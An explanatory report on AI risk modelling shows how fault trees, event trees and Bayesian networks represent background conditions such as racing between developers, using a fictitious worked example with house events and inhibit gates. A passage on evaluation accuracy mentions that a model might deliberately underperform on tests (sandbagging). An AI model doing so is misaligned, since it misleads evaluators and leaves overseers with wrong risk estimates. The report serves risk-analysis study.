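# How AI risk models represent background conditions in fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

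## Background conditions and the three kinds of risk model

An analyst uses a risk model of advanced AI to describe how a hazard, or source of risk, could lead to harm and to estimate how likely that is. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide this work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Many of the tools come from older fields, especially nuclear engineering. This report covers three of them: fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks.

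A background condition is a state of the world that changes how likely the steps to harm are without being one of those steps. Rivalry between AI developers is one example. If a rival is about to release first, a developer's testers may have less time, which makes them more likely to miss dangerous behaviour in a new model. Analysts can include such a condition in a risk model in several ways, and their choice affects what they can calculate.

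### Racing, regulation and direct causes

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) name the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They argue that competition pushes companies and states to rush development, put profit before safety and cede control to AI systems, even though nobody benefits from the result. They class the race as an "environmental/structural" cause and rogue AI as an internal one. That seems right, because racing does not injure anyone by itself. It leads to harm through other events, for example when shortened testing lets a flaw reach the public that longer testing would have caught.

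Weak regulation works in much the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers would withhold it voluntarily at a sign of trouble, and whether anyone obliges them to. Where no law requires a delay, the decision depends on the company's willingness, which is presumably lowest when a competitor is close behind. Weak regulation and racing therefore interact, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose safety regulation as one remedy for racing.

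One way to tell a background condition from a step is to write up the accident as a timeline. "The evaluation missed the flaw" can be given a date, while "developers were racing" was true before the first entry and probably still true after the last. A step also has to happen for harm to come by that route, but racing does not, because evaluators also miss flaws when developers aren't racing, though less often.

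Some developers have limited their definitions of catastrophe to harm that a model causes directly. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk published in September 2023, limited catastrophic events to large-scale devastation that is "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that this wording overlooks indirect and contributing causes, such as an international AI arms race that makes conflict between states more likely. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* was similarly limited to catastrophic outcomes that could arise as a "direct result" of developing or releasing a model.

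Anthropic no longer uses the 2023 wording. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version listed on 2 December 2026, "catastrophic risk" refers generally to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The definition includes no test of direct causation. Anthropic also writes in the introduction that the overall level of risk depends on many developers, and that if one of them paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers' systems, it must now also publish an analysis of the competitive landscape.

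The other two companies' frameworks are less clear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, defines severe harm by its size: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes any material risk of severe harm that the company can foresee from its most advanced models, whether the harm arises while the company is developing or storing a model or after release. The opening sentence of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* refers to capabilities that "could lead to" severe, large-scale outcomes. That wording is looser than "direct result", although the sentence is not a definition.

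The importance of these changes is easy to overstate, because a definition of catastrophe determines which outcomes count but not what their probabilities depend on. A company could keep the 2023 wording, count only the harm that its own model directly causes, and still conclude that racing makes such harm many times more likely. However, the old wording did exclude the case Kasirzadeh has in mind, where AI is the background condition and something else, such as a war, causes the damage.

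### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree runs backwards from a single outcome. The analyst chooses the harmful outcome to explain, called the top event, and works down through the faults that would produce it. Gates join one level to the next. An AND gate passes a fault upward only if all its inputs occur; an OR gate needs at least one. The analysis stops at basic events, to which the analyst gives a probability and which get no further breakdown. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a course text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the example of a plant that has two diesel generators and a battery:

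> All onsite DC power fails ← AND ← generator 1 fails, generator 2 fails, battery fails

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any of them were removed. The tree above has one, containing all three failures. If its AND gate were an OR gate, it would have three, each containing one failure, and any single failure would black out the plant. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), the technical manual for the Commission's risk assessment software, explains how a program finds the minimal cut sets of a larger tree. Starting at the top, the program replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain. It then discards any combination that contains a smaller sufficient one. For instance, if A and B together cause the top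 event, the set of A, B and C is redundant.

The program calculates the probability of a cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its basic events. This is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. SAPHIRE always treats basic events as independent, so an analyst who believes otherwise has to build the dependence into the tree.

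Vesely and colleagues also caution that a fault tree covers only the faults that contribute to its one top event and that the analyst considers credible. They add that it is primarily a qualitative model, in which the gates and events make up the logic and probabilities are added later, if at all. An analyst can therefore include a background condition in the logic, where a reader of the diagram will see it, or only in the probabilities, where a reader probably won't.

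An event tree runs the other way. It begins with an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and follows what happens next. At each safety system or operator action the tree branches, usually into success and failure. For the plant with the generators and the battery, a small event tree might look like this:

> Outside power fails → do the generators start? → if yes, safe shutdown; if no → does the battery last until repair? → if yes, safe shutdown; if no, core damage

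Each route from the initiating event to an end point is a path, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. This tree has three paths, one of which ends badly. If every path branches in two at every question, the number of paths doubles with each question, and ten questions give 1,024 paths. The later probabilities are conditional on the earlier branches. For example, the battery's chance of lasting is calculated given that the generators have failed, and whatever stopped the generators may have harmed the battery as well.

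Fault trees can supply the probabilities used in event trees. For example, a fault tree with "the generators do not start" as its top event can give the probability of that failure. In SAPHIRE, the top event of a fault tree is usually a heading from an event tree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale application of the two methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into observable sub-events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities according to the logical structure to get an overall estimate.

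Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the study but doubt that its methods transfer to AI without substantial adaptation. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can broadly identify the ways a system may fail before it fails. That assumption works for pumps and valves because engineers know their components and operating limits well. Language models operate in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and their failures can be hard to recognise. This is a problem for all three kinds of model, because analysts cannot assign a probability to a step they haven't thought of.

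Bayesian networks are younger. Jackson and colleagues credit Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, with formalising them as a language for probabilistic reasoning. A network consists of nodes, each standing for a variable, and arrows, each running from one variable to another that depends on it. The arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows into it. Here is a network for the two generators on a winter night:

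> Generator 1 fails ← cold weather → generator 2 fails

The table for generator 1 needs two failure probabilities, one for cold weather and one for mild. If the quality of the fuel mattered too, good or bad, the table would need four, and each further two-valued influence would double it again. The node for the weather has no arrows into it, so its table is just the probability of a cold night. To find the probability of any complete state of affairs, the analyst multiplies one entry from each table:

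P(cold, both fail) = P(cold) × P(generator 1 fails | cold) × P(generator 2 fails | cold)

Here the vertical bar means "given". The weather is a background condition, but the network represents it in the same way as the failures. Jackson and colleagues see two main attractions of Bayesian networks for AI risk. The networks represent dependence explicitly, and analysts can update the estimates as evidence arrives from capability tests or real incidents. The drawbacks they identify are that large networks take a lot of computation, the tables require many probabilities, and well-calibrated figures are hard to get from experts.

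### What a probability takes for granted

The law of total probability connects a probability that makes no mention of a condition with the probabilities that do mention it. For any two events A and B,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability that both A and B occur, divided by the probability of B. The law of total probability gives P(A) as the average of A's probability in each state of the world, weighted by the probability of that state. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, but there can be more than two. For example, an analyst could distinguish no racing, moderate racing and intense racing, and the sum would then have three terms.

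Smith and colleagues argue more generally in the SAPHIRE manual that every probability is conditional, because whoever states it relies on all the background information available at the time. Strictly, one should write P(A | K), where K is that information. Like nearly everyone, they leave out K to keep the formulas readable, but they tell the reader to treat it as implied.

In a power station, this habit probably does little harm, at least among engineers who work with the same plant and maintenance records. With AI, the unwritten K may include many assumptions, such as that developers have months for testing, that no government will step in, and that the leading company is well ahead. These conditions can change within a year, and two experts answering the same question may assume different ones. If one expert puts the chance of a missed flaw at 0.5 and the other at 0.1, they may disagree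 about how good evaluations are, or they may agree about that and disagree only about whether developers are racing. A reader cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

### The running example

The running example is fictitious, and its numbers are not based on data or expert judgement. A developer is about to release an AI model. Racing between developers (R) has a probability of 0.4. The model has a dangerous flaw (M) with probability 0.1, whether or not there is racing. Two safeguards protect the public from such a flaw: an evaluation before release, and oversight after release that would let the developer notice trouble and withdraw the model in time. E is the event that the evaluation would miss such a flaw, and O is the event that oversight would fail. Harm (H) requires M, E and O together.

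| Event | Probability under racing | Probability without racing |
|---|---|---|
| M: the model has a dangerous flaw | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E: evaluation would miss the flaw | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| O: oversight after release would fail | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Given R, the three events are independent, so E and O are independent within each column of the table. They are not independent overall, because a flaw missed by the evaluation is some evidence that developers are racing, and racing weakens oversight. Someone who already knows whether developers are racing learns nothing more about oversight from the missed flaw.

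Holding M at 0.1 in both columns is a debatable simplification. If competition leads companies to rush development, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, it would probably produce more flawed models as well as weaker checks on them. Keeping M fixed confines the effect of racing to the two safeguards, where it is easier to follow. Treating racing as either present or absent is also a simplification. The 0.4 represents an analyst's uncertainty about which of the two states holds, not how intense the racing is.

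The law of total probability gives the overall chance that the evaluation would miss a flaw:

P(E) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26

An analyst who assumes racing would write P(E) = 0.5, one who assumes no racing would write 0.1, and one who thinks racing is 40 per cent likely would write 0.26. None of them has made a mistake, because each conditions on a different K, even though they all write the result as P(E).

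For harm, the calculation starts with each state of the world separately. Since the events are independent once R is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

P(H | R) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

P(H | not R) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Weighting the two results by the probability of each state gives the exact answer:

P(H) = 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.008 + 0.0006 = 0.0086

M has the same probability in both states, so that probability can be factored out: 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0086, or about one release in 116. Racing makes the evaluation five times as likely to fail and oversight four times as likely. Because harm requires both safeguards to fail, these effects multiply, making harm twenty times as likely under racing as without it.

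A plain fault tree for this case would have H at the top, a single AND gate and three basic events, M, E and O. It would have one minimal cut set and would not include racing. A plain event tree that starts from M and branches on E and then on O would also leave racing out. To include it, the analyst needs one of four extra devices. In a Bayesian network, racing can be a parent node, which has an arrow into another variable, and the analyst states that variable's probabilities separately for each value of the parent. In an event tree, a conditioning branch splits the tree on whether there is racing, and the later probabilities depend on the branch. In a fault tree, the analyst can use an inhibit gate, which passes an event upward only if a stated condition holds, or a house event, which is an input the analyst sets to true or false before solving the tree.

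## House events: switching a condition on or off

A house event is an input that an analyst sets to true or false before solving a fault tree. It is named after its symbol, which looks like a small house. To include racing as a house event, an analyst adds it to the tree and solves the tree twice, once with racing switched on and once with it off. This gives a separate probability of harm for each case.

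### From expected event to switch

In their handbook, Vesely and colleagues define the symbol more narrowly, using it for an event that is "normally expected to occur" and is not itself a fault, such as a phase change in a dynamic system. For example, a rocket dropping its first stage on schedule is not a fault, but from then on the mission depends on the second-stage engine.

Racing only partly fits this definition. It is not a fault in the way that a broken pump is, but analysts may well disagree about whether to expect it. For background conditions, it is more useful to think of a house event as a switch, an idea that is about as old. Stewart (1981), in *Interim Reliability Evaluation Program Browns Ferry Team Fault Tree Guide*, a manual for analysts of a US nuclear plant from the same month as the handbook, writes that the house "serves as a switch". When a condition holds, the house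 turns on the events that count as faults under that condition. Otherwise, it turns them off.

Stewart's reason for using house events is that many failures matter only in certain circumstances. For example, an analyst should not count a diesel generator's failure to start as a fault when nobody needs the generator. The analyst can therefore use an AND gate to join the house event "outside power is lost" to the event "the generator does not start".

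A house can also feed an OR gate. One of Stewart's trees concerns the automatic shutdown of a reactor, which either a high-pressure channel or a low-flow channel can trigger. Some accidents do not involve high pressure, so the high-pressure channel cannot trigger the shutdown. To represent these accidents, Stewart uses an OR gate to join the house "high pressure not applicable" to the failure of the high-pressure channel. Turning the house on then has the same effect as losing that channel.

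Software later took over applying the switches. *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual* (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993) lists pruning branches with house events among the routine steps a program performs before it looks for cut sets.

### Pruning the tree

Pruning removes the parts of a tree that the switches have already decided. Smith and colleagues set out the rules in the manual for SAPHIRE 8:

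| Gate | If one input is true | If one input is false |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Delete the input and keep the gate | The gate becomes false |
| OR | The gate becomes true | Delete the input and keep the gate |

An AND gate needs all its inputs to be true, so a true house event leaves the result to the other inputs and a false one makes the gate false. An OR gate needs only one true input, so a true house event makes the gate true and a false one has no effect. SAPHIRE has a third setting, "ignore", which deletes the input from either kind of gate.

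A gate that has become true or false is itself an input to the gate above it, where the program applies the same rules again. In this way a single switch can remove a whole branch. The manual has an example with five events, which keep their numbers here:

> Top event ← OR ← (1 AND 6), (1 AND 5), (3 AND 4)

Suppose that events 4 and 6 are false. The gate for 1 and 6 becomes false, and so does the gate for 3 and 4. The OR gate then loses both of these inputs, which leaves a much smaller tree:

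> Top event ← AND ← 1, 5

Event 3 has gone as well, although nobody set it to anything, because it could contribute only together with event 4.

Pruning sometimes determines whether the top event can occur. SAPHIRE lets the analyst treat any event as a house event, including an ordinary failure. In the plant with two diesel generators and a battery, setting "battery fails" to false makes the AND gate at the top false, and the program displays a message that the top event cannot occur. If the analyst sets it to true instead, the program deletes it and the tree contains only the two generator failures.

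### Why true differs from probability 1

Smith and colleagues explain that a house setting changes the logic of the tree, so the program has to find the cut sets again. A new probability only requires the program to recalculate the cut sets it already has. PTC's *House Event*, a help page for a commercial fault tree program, nevertheless describes turning a house event on as setting its probability to 1, and the SAPHIRE manual uses similar shorthand.

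If the house event "battery fails" is set to true, the plant has one minimal cut set with two events, the two generator failures. If "battery fails" is instead a basic event with a probability of 1, the cut set has three events. The calculated probability of a blackout is the same, but a reader who counts the events to see how many more failures would cause a blackout will get three instead of two.

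In other trees, the calculated probability also changes. Suppose the top event occurs if B occurs with either A or C, where B has a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.5. The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {B, C}. Setting A to true makes the OR gate for A and C true, and pruning leaves only the cut set {B}, with a probability of 0.1.

Giving A a probability of 1 instead leaves both cut sets in place, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. By default SAPHIRE combines cut sets with a formula called the minimal cut set upper bound, which multiplies together the chances that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the product from 1:

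1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.145

The correct answer is still 0.1, since A is certain and the result depends only on B. The formula overstates it by 45 per cent because it treats the two cut sets as independent, although both contain B. An exact method, which SAPHIRE has for small problems, would give 0.1 either way.

Modelling a background condition as a basic event with a probability of 1 has the advantage of keeping it visible in the results. Racing, for example, then appears in the cut sets next to the missed flaw and the failed oversight. If racing is instead a house event set to true, it normally disappears from the cut sets, so readers can't tell from them that the analyst assumed it.

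### Setting many switches together

A scenario usually involves more than one condition. A pessimistic AI scenario might combine racing, weak regulation and no duty to report incidents. Setting each switch by hand is slow and error-prone, so programs let the analyst save a group of settings under a name. In SAPHIRE, such a group is called a flag set.

*Advanced SAPHIRE 8* (Smith, Knudsen and colleagues, 2016), a training course for the software, explains that a flag set can switch events to true, false or ignore, and can adjust some processing options, but cannot change a probability. Raising a failure probability from 0.002 to 0.1, for instance, requires a change set. The program can also assign different flag sets to different paths of an event tree.

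RiskA, a Chinese program for the same kind of work, has a similar feature. *Processing of Switching Events Sets in Reliability and Probabilistic Safety Assessment Program* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes sets of switches that the analyst attaches to a particular calculation. These settings override any values the house events have in the tree, so the analyst can use one tree for several scenarios without redrawing it. An event may be true in one set and false in another, but it can have only one value within a set.

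Chen and colleagues checked the method against RiskSpectrum, an established commercial program, on six test cases. In one fault tree they set three events to true and three to false, and both programs produced 307 minimal cut sets and the same probability for the top event. Their results also agreed in the other five cases. This is good evidence that the software applies the switches correctly, but the tests don't show whether an analyst has chosen sensible ones.

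### The running example with a switch

In the running example, racing makes a missed flaw more likely but not certain. A house event cannot express this directly, because it changes a tree's logic, not the probabilities of its basic events. If the analyst joins racing (R) and the missed flaw (E) with an AND gate, the evaluation can fail only under racing, and the probability of harm with R false is 0 instead of 0.001. If the analyst instead joins R to E with one OR gate and to the failure of oversight (O) with another, both safeguards are certain to fail under racing. The probability of harm under racing is then 0.1, five times the correct figure.

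An all-or-nothing switch suits some conditions. Suppose the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and nobody can withdraw it, so the kind of oversight in the running example is bound to fail. An analyst could represent this by joining a house event, "the weights are public", to O with an OR gate. Without racing, switching it on would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

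Racing weakens the safeguards without disabling them, so it needs a different construction. The analyst splits each affected event into two versions, one for each state of the condition, and lets the switch choose between them:

E = (E-under-racing AND R) OR (E-without-racing AND NOT R)

O = (O-under-racing AND R) OR (O-without-racing AND NOT R)

Each version takes its probability from the matching column of the running example's table, so E-under-racing has 0.5 and E-without-racing has 0.1. The flawed model (M) needs only one version because racing does not affect it.

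Stewart's tree for a storage tank without nitrogen is a close precedent. It has one branch for when the compressor is on and another for when it is off. Each branch has its own house event, and the analyst must turn on only one at a time, but the gates do not prevent both from being on. If racing and its absence had separate house events and the analyst turned on both by mistake, E would occur if either of its versions did, with a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The same mistake would give 0.46 for O and 0.0253 for harm, which is higher than the correct figure for either state. Using a single switch and its negation prevents this.

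Now set R to true. In the formula for E, R is a true input to an AND gate, so the program deletes it and E-under-racing remains. NOT R is false, so the gate for E-without-racing becomes false and the OR gate loses it. The same happens in the formula for O. The whole tree shrinks to one AND gate with three basic events:

> H ← AND ← M, E-under-racing, O-under-racing

P(H | R) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

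With R set to false, the other versions survive:

> H ← AND ← M, E-without-racing, O-without-racing

P(H | not R) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

These are the figures that the direct calculation gave for each state of the world. To get the overall probability, the analyst has to leave the tree and apply the law of total probability by hand:

P(H) = 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0086

Neither version of the tree uses the 0.4, because R is on in one and off in the other. An analyst could give R a probability, but that would make it an uncertain event instead of a house event, which raises other problems.

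In SAPHIRE, the analyst can instead draw the plain tree with M, E and O, and write a change set that replaces the probabilities of E and O with their values under racing. The two runs give 0.02 and 0.001 as before, with far less drawing. But racing then appears nowhere in the diagram, so someone who sees only the tree cannot tell that its probabilities depend on racing, as they could with the paired construction.

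However, the paired construction grows quickly with the number of conditions. A safeguard that depends on three two-valued conditions needs eight versions, each with its own probability, and covering every combination takes eight runs. This is manageable for a handful of conditions, but an analyst with ten would have to choose a few scenarios.

### Uses and limits of the two results

Keeping the results separate is often useful. The figures 0.02 and 0.001 show how much racing matters, which can't be worked out from 0.0086 alone. They also remain valid if the analyst revises the probability of racing.

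Switches suit stress tests, in which an analyst asks how high the risk would be if several conditions were unfavourable at once. With racing on and the weights public, the only remaining protection against a flawed model is an evaluation that misses half of such flaws. The probability of harm is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one release in 20. The analyst does not have to estimate how likely that combination is, and the result may still be a reason to prepare for it.

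Perhaps the best use is for conditions on which nobody can put a credible probability. Whether a government will pass a particular law in the next two years may be such a case. If p stands for the unknown probability of racing, the two results give

P(H) = 0.02 × p + 0.001 × (1 − p) = 0.001 + 0.019 × p

Whatever p is, the probability of harm lies between 0.001 and 0.02. Suppose the developer will not accept a probability above 0.005. The probability of harm exceeds this limit when p is above about 0.21, so experts who put the chance of racing anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 can agree that the release is too risky without agreeing on p.

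A house event's main limitation is that it does not help the analyst estimate p, the probability that the condition holds. The analyst chooses the setting, and nothing in the tree shows whether that setting matches the world. Estimation is harder with several conditions, because the analyst needs a probability for every combination. Suppose racing has a probability of 0.4 and weak regulation 0.5. The probability that both hold is 0.2 if they are independent, but 0.4 if racing never occurs without weak regulation. The analyst therefore cannot calculate the probability of a combination from the separate probabilities alone.

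Evidence also doesn't change a switch's setting. A missed flaw is some evidence of racing, but in the tree R stays wherever the analyst set it. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem to revise the weights, but that calculation happens outside the tree.

### Fixed assumptions as unlabelled switches

Many risk models contain no house events but make a single assumption about regulation or the defences in place. Such a model behaves like a fault tree with an unlabelled house event. Suppose one analyst takes for granted that developers are not racing, draws a tree with M, E and O, and reports a probability of harm of 0.001. Another analyst uses the paired construction and sets R to false. After pruning, the two trees have the same gates and probabilities, but only the second analyst can reverse the assumption by setting R to true.

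If the first analyst added a sentence stating the assumption, readers would know when the figure applies. They still would not know what happens under racing, because the analyst never estimated how the safeguards perform in that case. Stewart considered both options in 1981 and preferred to put conditions into the model because this made it more versatile.

A recent AI example is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It sets out a procedure for estimating how much AI adds to risks such as cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues present it as one of two methodological approaches in the field. Experts estimate how likely each step of an attack is to succeed if the attackers have an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A Bayesian network combines these estimates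 to turn a real model's benchmark scores into a figure for risk.

Murray and colleagues write that their results are "predicated on the assumption" that the evaluations supplying these scores are accurate. In fault tree terms, this assumption is a house event set to true. It could be false because testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case the model is more capable than its score suggests, and every estimate that relies on the score is likely to be too low.

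Murray and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and propose that future models represent it. They expect that the probability of such underestimation would then influence the results more than any other parameter. Users of the current models cannot vary this condition.

The treatment of defences is less clear-cut. Murray and colleagues ask the experts which AI capabilities would help attackers overcome "existing defenses". Their instructions for simulated experts acknowledge that defences vary between targets and ask for the average chance of success. Averaging in this way is closer to the law of total probability than to a switch. But the average covers defences as they stand, so it still fixes the assumption that they will not change much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion paper by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), fixes another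 condition by defining one of its main risk figures for attackers with "unrestricted access" to the AI.

A model rests on too many assumptions to give each one a switch, and most don't need one because they are very safe or make little difference. A switch is worth adding when a condition could plausibly change within the period the model covers and would change the answer considerably. The accuracy of evaluations seems to meet both criteria. Defences may not, since the models look only twelve months ahead, although AI could change defences within that time.

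The expert time required is a better reason for leaving switches out. Murray and colleagues report that completing one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. Adding a second setting for a condition would mean asking those experts again about every step it affects. Simulated experts, for which the team prompts a language model to answer as various cybersecurity specialists, would require much less of this time. When the team varied the strength of the defender in a test scenario, the simulated estimates changed in a coherent way. This suggests that analysts could get at least a rough figure for the second setting, though it does not show that the estimates are accurate.

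## Inhibit gates: making a condition necessary for harm

The condition on an inhibit gate, unlike a house event, can have a probability, so an analyst can include the 40 per cent chance of racing in the tree and calculate a single probability of harm. But the gate also makes the condition necessary in the tree, because no event can pass upward through the gate without it.

### A condition beside the gate

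Vesely and colleagues draw the gate as a hexagon with one input below it and an ellipse to its right. The input causes the output, but only if the condition in the ellipse holds. They call this condition a conditioning event. One of their examples is a chemical reaction that needs a catalyst, which does not take part in the reaction but has to be there:

> Reaction goes to completion ← INHIBIT (catalyst is present) ← all reagents are present

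Another example is a frozen gasoline line. The input is a low temperature, and the condition is that the temperature is below the point at which gasoline freezes. This example is slightly awkward, because the input and the condition both describe the temperature. NASA's later version of the handbook, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), replaces the gasoline line with an O-ring, a flexible seal that fails only when it is too cold for its material to be pliable. The input is "existence of temperature T", so the condition alone determines whether the O-ring fails.

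The condition does not have to be a fault. Vesely and colleagues want analysts to write every linked event in a fault tree as a fault, but they make an exception for remarks, such as those in ellipses. PTC's help page *Conditional Event* gives the example of fuel and a heat source producing a fire, given the presence of oxygen. Someone investigating a warehouse fire will ask who left the heater on, but probably won't ask why oxygen was present.

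Some conditions for AI harm are not faults either. Developers set out to build capable models, so the existence of one that could do serious damage is not in itself a fault. Racing between companies may also be nobody's failure, because each company may be responding sensibly to the others. Putting racing in an ellipse shows readers that it is a circumstance in which the safeguards have to work, rather than a safeguard that failed. But readers may then assume that racing can't be changed, although companies and governments can do something about it.

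### The same calculation as an AND gate

Vesely and colleagues call the inhibit gate "a special case of the AND-gate", and the two are calculated the same way. PTC's *Inhibit Gate* gives a truth table for a gate with two inputs and a condition. The output occurs in only one of the eight combinations, when both inputs and the condition are true. An AND gate with three inputs has the same table.

An analyst could therefore replace every inhibit gate in a tree with an AND gate and get the same minimal cut sets and probabilities. PTC says the inhibit gate's main purpose is visual emphasis. According to ReliaSoft's *Inhibit Gates*, a help page for a competing program, the gate "does not really provide any additional modeling capabilities".

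The inhibit gate also shares a trap with the AND gate. If A is the input and C the condition, the probability of the output is

P(A and C) = P(C) × P(A | C)

The second factor, the input's conditional probability, may differ greatly from its overall probability. Software such as SAPHIRE multiplies the numbers the analyst enters, so the analyst has to enter the conditional probability.

An inhibit gate makes no difference to the result when its condition is certain. Vesely and colleagues analyse a tank that a pump fills to its working pressure in 60 seconds. If the pump runs for longer, the tank might conceivably survive, but under their "No Miracles" rule the analyst assumes that it will rupture. They record this assumption with an inhibit gate that has the overlong pumping as its input, and the gate disappears when they reduce the tree to its essentials.

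### Racing as the condition

To put racing in the running example, the analyst places an inhibit gate above the AND gate for the flawed model (M), the missed flaw (E) and the failed oversight (O):

> H ← INHIBIT (developers are racing) ← AND ← M, E, O

Since harm gets through this gate only under racing, the three events need their probabilities under racing, which together give 0.02 as before. The gate multiplies this by the probability of racing:

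0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008

An analyst who used the input's overall probability, 0.0086, would get 0.4 × 0.0086 = 0.00344. That is less than half the correct figure for this gate, because 0.0086 is an average that includes cases without racing, where safeguards are better.

The 0.008 is the probability that developers are racing and harm occurs. The missing 0.0006 is the probability that they are not racing and harm still occurs. It is 7 per cent of the total of 0.0086, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any real estimate.

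The tree's structure is the bigger problem. Its only minimal cut set is now {R, M, E, O}, where R is racing, so removing any one of these events prevents the top event. If the probability of racing fell to zero, the calculated probability of harm would too, even though the correct value is 0.001. A regulator who relied on this tree could conclude that an agreement to end the race would make evaluations unnecessary.

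The size of the numerical error also depends on how likely racing is. These are the results for four probabilities, with everything else in the example unchanged:

| Probability of racing | Harm according to the gate | Correct probability of harm | Share of harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.0181 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.0086 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0029 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00195 | 49% |

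PTC notes that the condition on an inhibit gate is generally either very common or very rare. Wrongly treating a very common condition as necessary causes little error, but if the condition is rare, the gate can leave out much of the risk. In the bottom row, for example, racing makes harm twenty times as likely, but about half the harm happens without it.

### Required for harm, or only making it likelier

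The general mistake is to treat a condition that raises a risk as necessary for it. In the running example, racing is present in 0.008 / 0.0086, or 93 per cent, of the cases in which harm occurs. Someone who studied a few of these cases might find racing in all of them and infer that harm requires it. But a condition is necessary only if the probability of harm without it is zero, and a collection of accidents cannot establish that. The analyst has to suppose that the condition is absent and check whether harm could still occur by any route the tree is meant to cover.

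Racing between AI companies does not seem to be a necessary condition for catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. With illustrative inputs, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent when the companies race for a commercial prize. It falls to 12 per cent if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 6 per cent if a common rule sets the pace for all three.

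Some risk remains without racing because, in the model, keeping a capable system in use and training a stronger one are both dangerous at any speed. Going slower mostly gives safety research more time to reduce these dangers. The percentages follow from Gan's assumptions, not from measurement. Still, it is hard to see why either danger would disappear without competition, and an inhibit gate conditioned on racing would reduce the 12 per cent to zero.

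Other writers on AI risk also describe racing as making harm more likely. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) put direct risks and "hazardous social conditions", including development races, in separate tiers. They say that a race makes developers more likely to overlook misalignment (system behaviour that conflicts with human interests), and makes accidental release more likely because security measures are harder to put in place in a hurry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes race dynamics among "amplifying factors", a term that implies some risk already exists, and describes these factors as operating independently of any particular capability or failure.

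There is at least one well-known model in which racing really is necessary. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes it less likely to win, and the winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds a rival succeeding, from 0 to 1, and *μ* measures how far the outcome depends on skill as opposed to cutting corners. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, then

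P(disaster) = 1 − μ / (e × n) if μ is less than e × n, and 0 otherwise

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the teams don't mind who wins (*e* = 0), they all choose complete safety and the probability of disaster is exactly 0. An inhibit gate conditioned on enmity would therefore be correct here.

However, this result depends on the assumption that teams can remove all risk by taking every precaution. If friendly teams that took the best possible precautions still faced a disaster probability of 0.01, enmity would no longer be necessary for disaster. The assumption is reasonable for studying what makes a race more dangerous, which was Armstrong and colleagues' aim, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that there is no danger without a race.

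Weak regulation is not necessary for harm either, because even a strict regulator can approve a model with a flaw that nobody knows how to detect.

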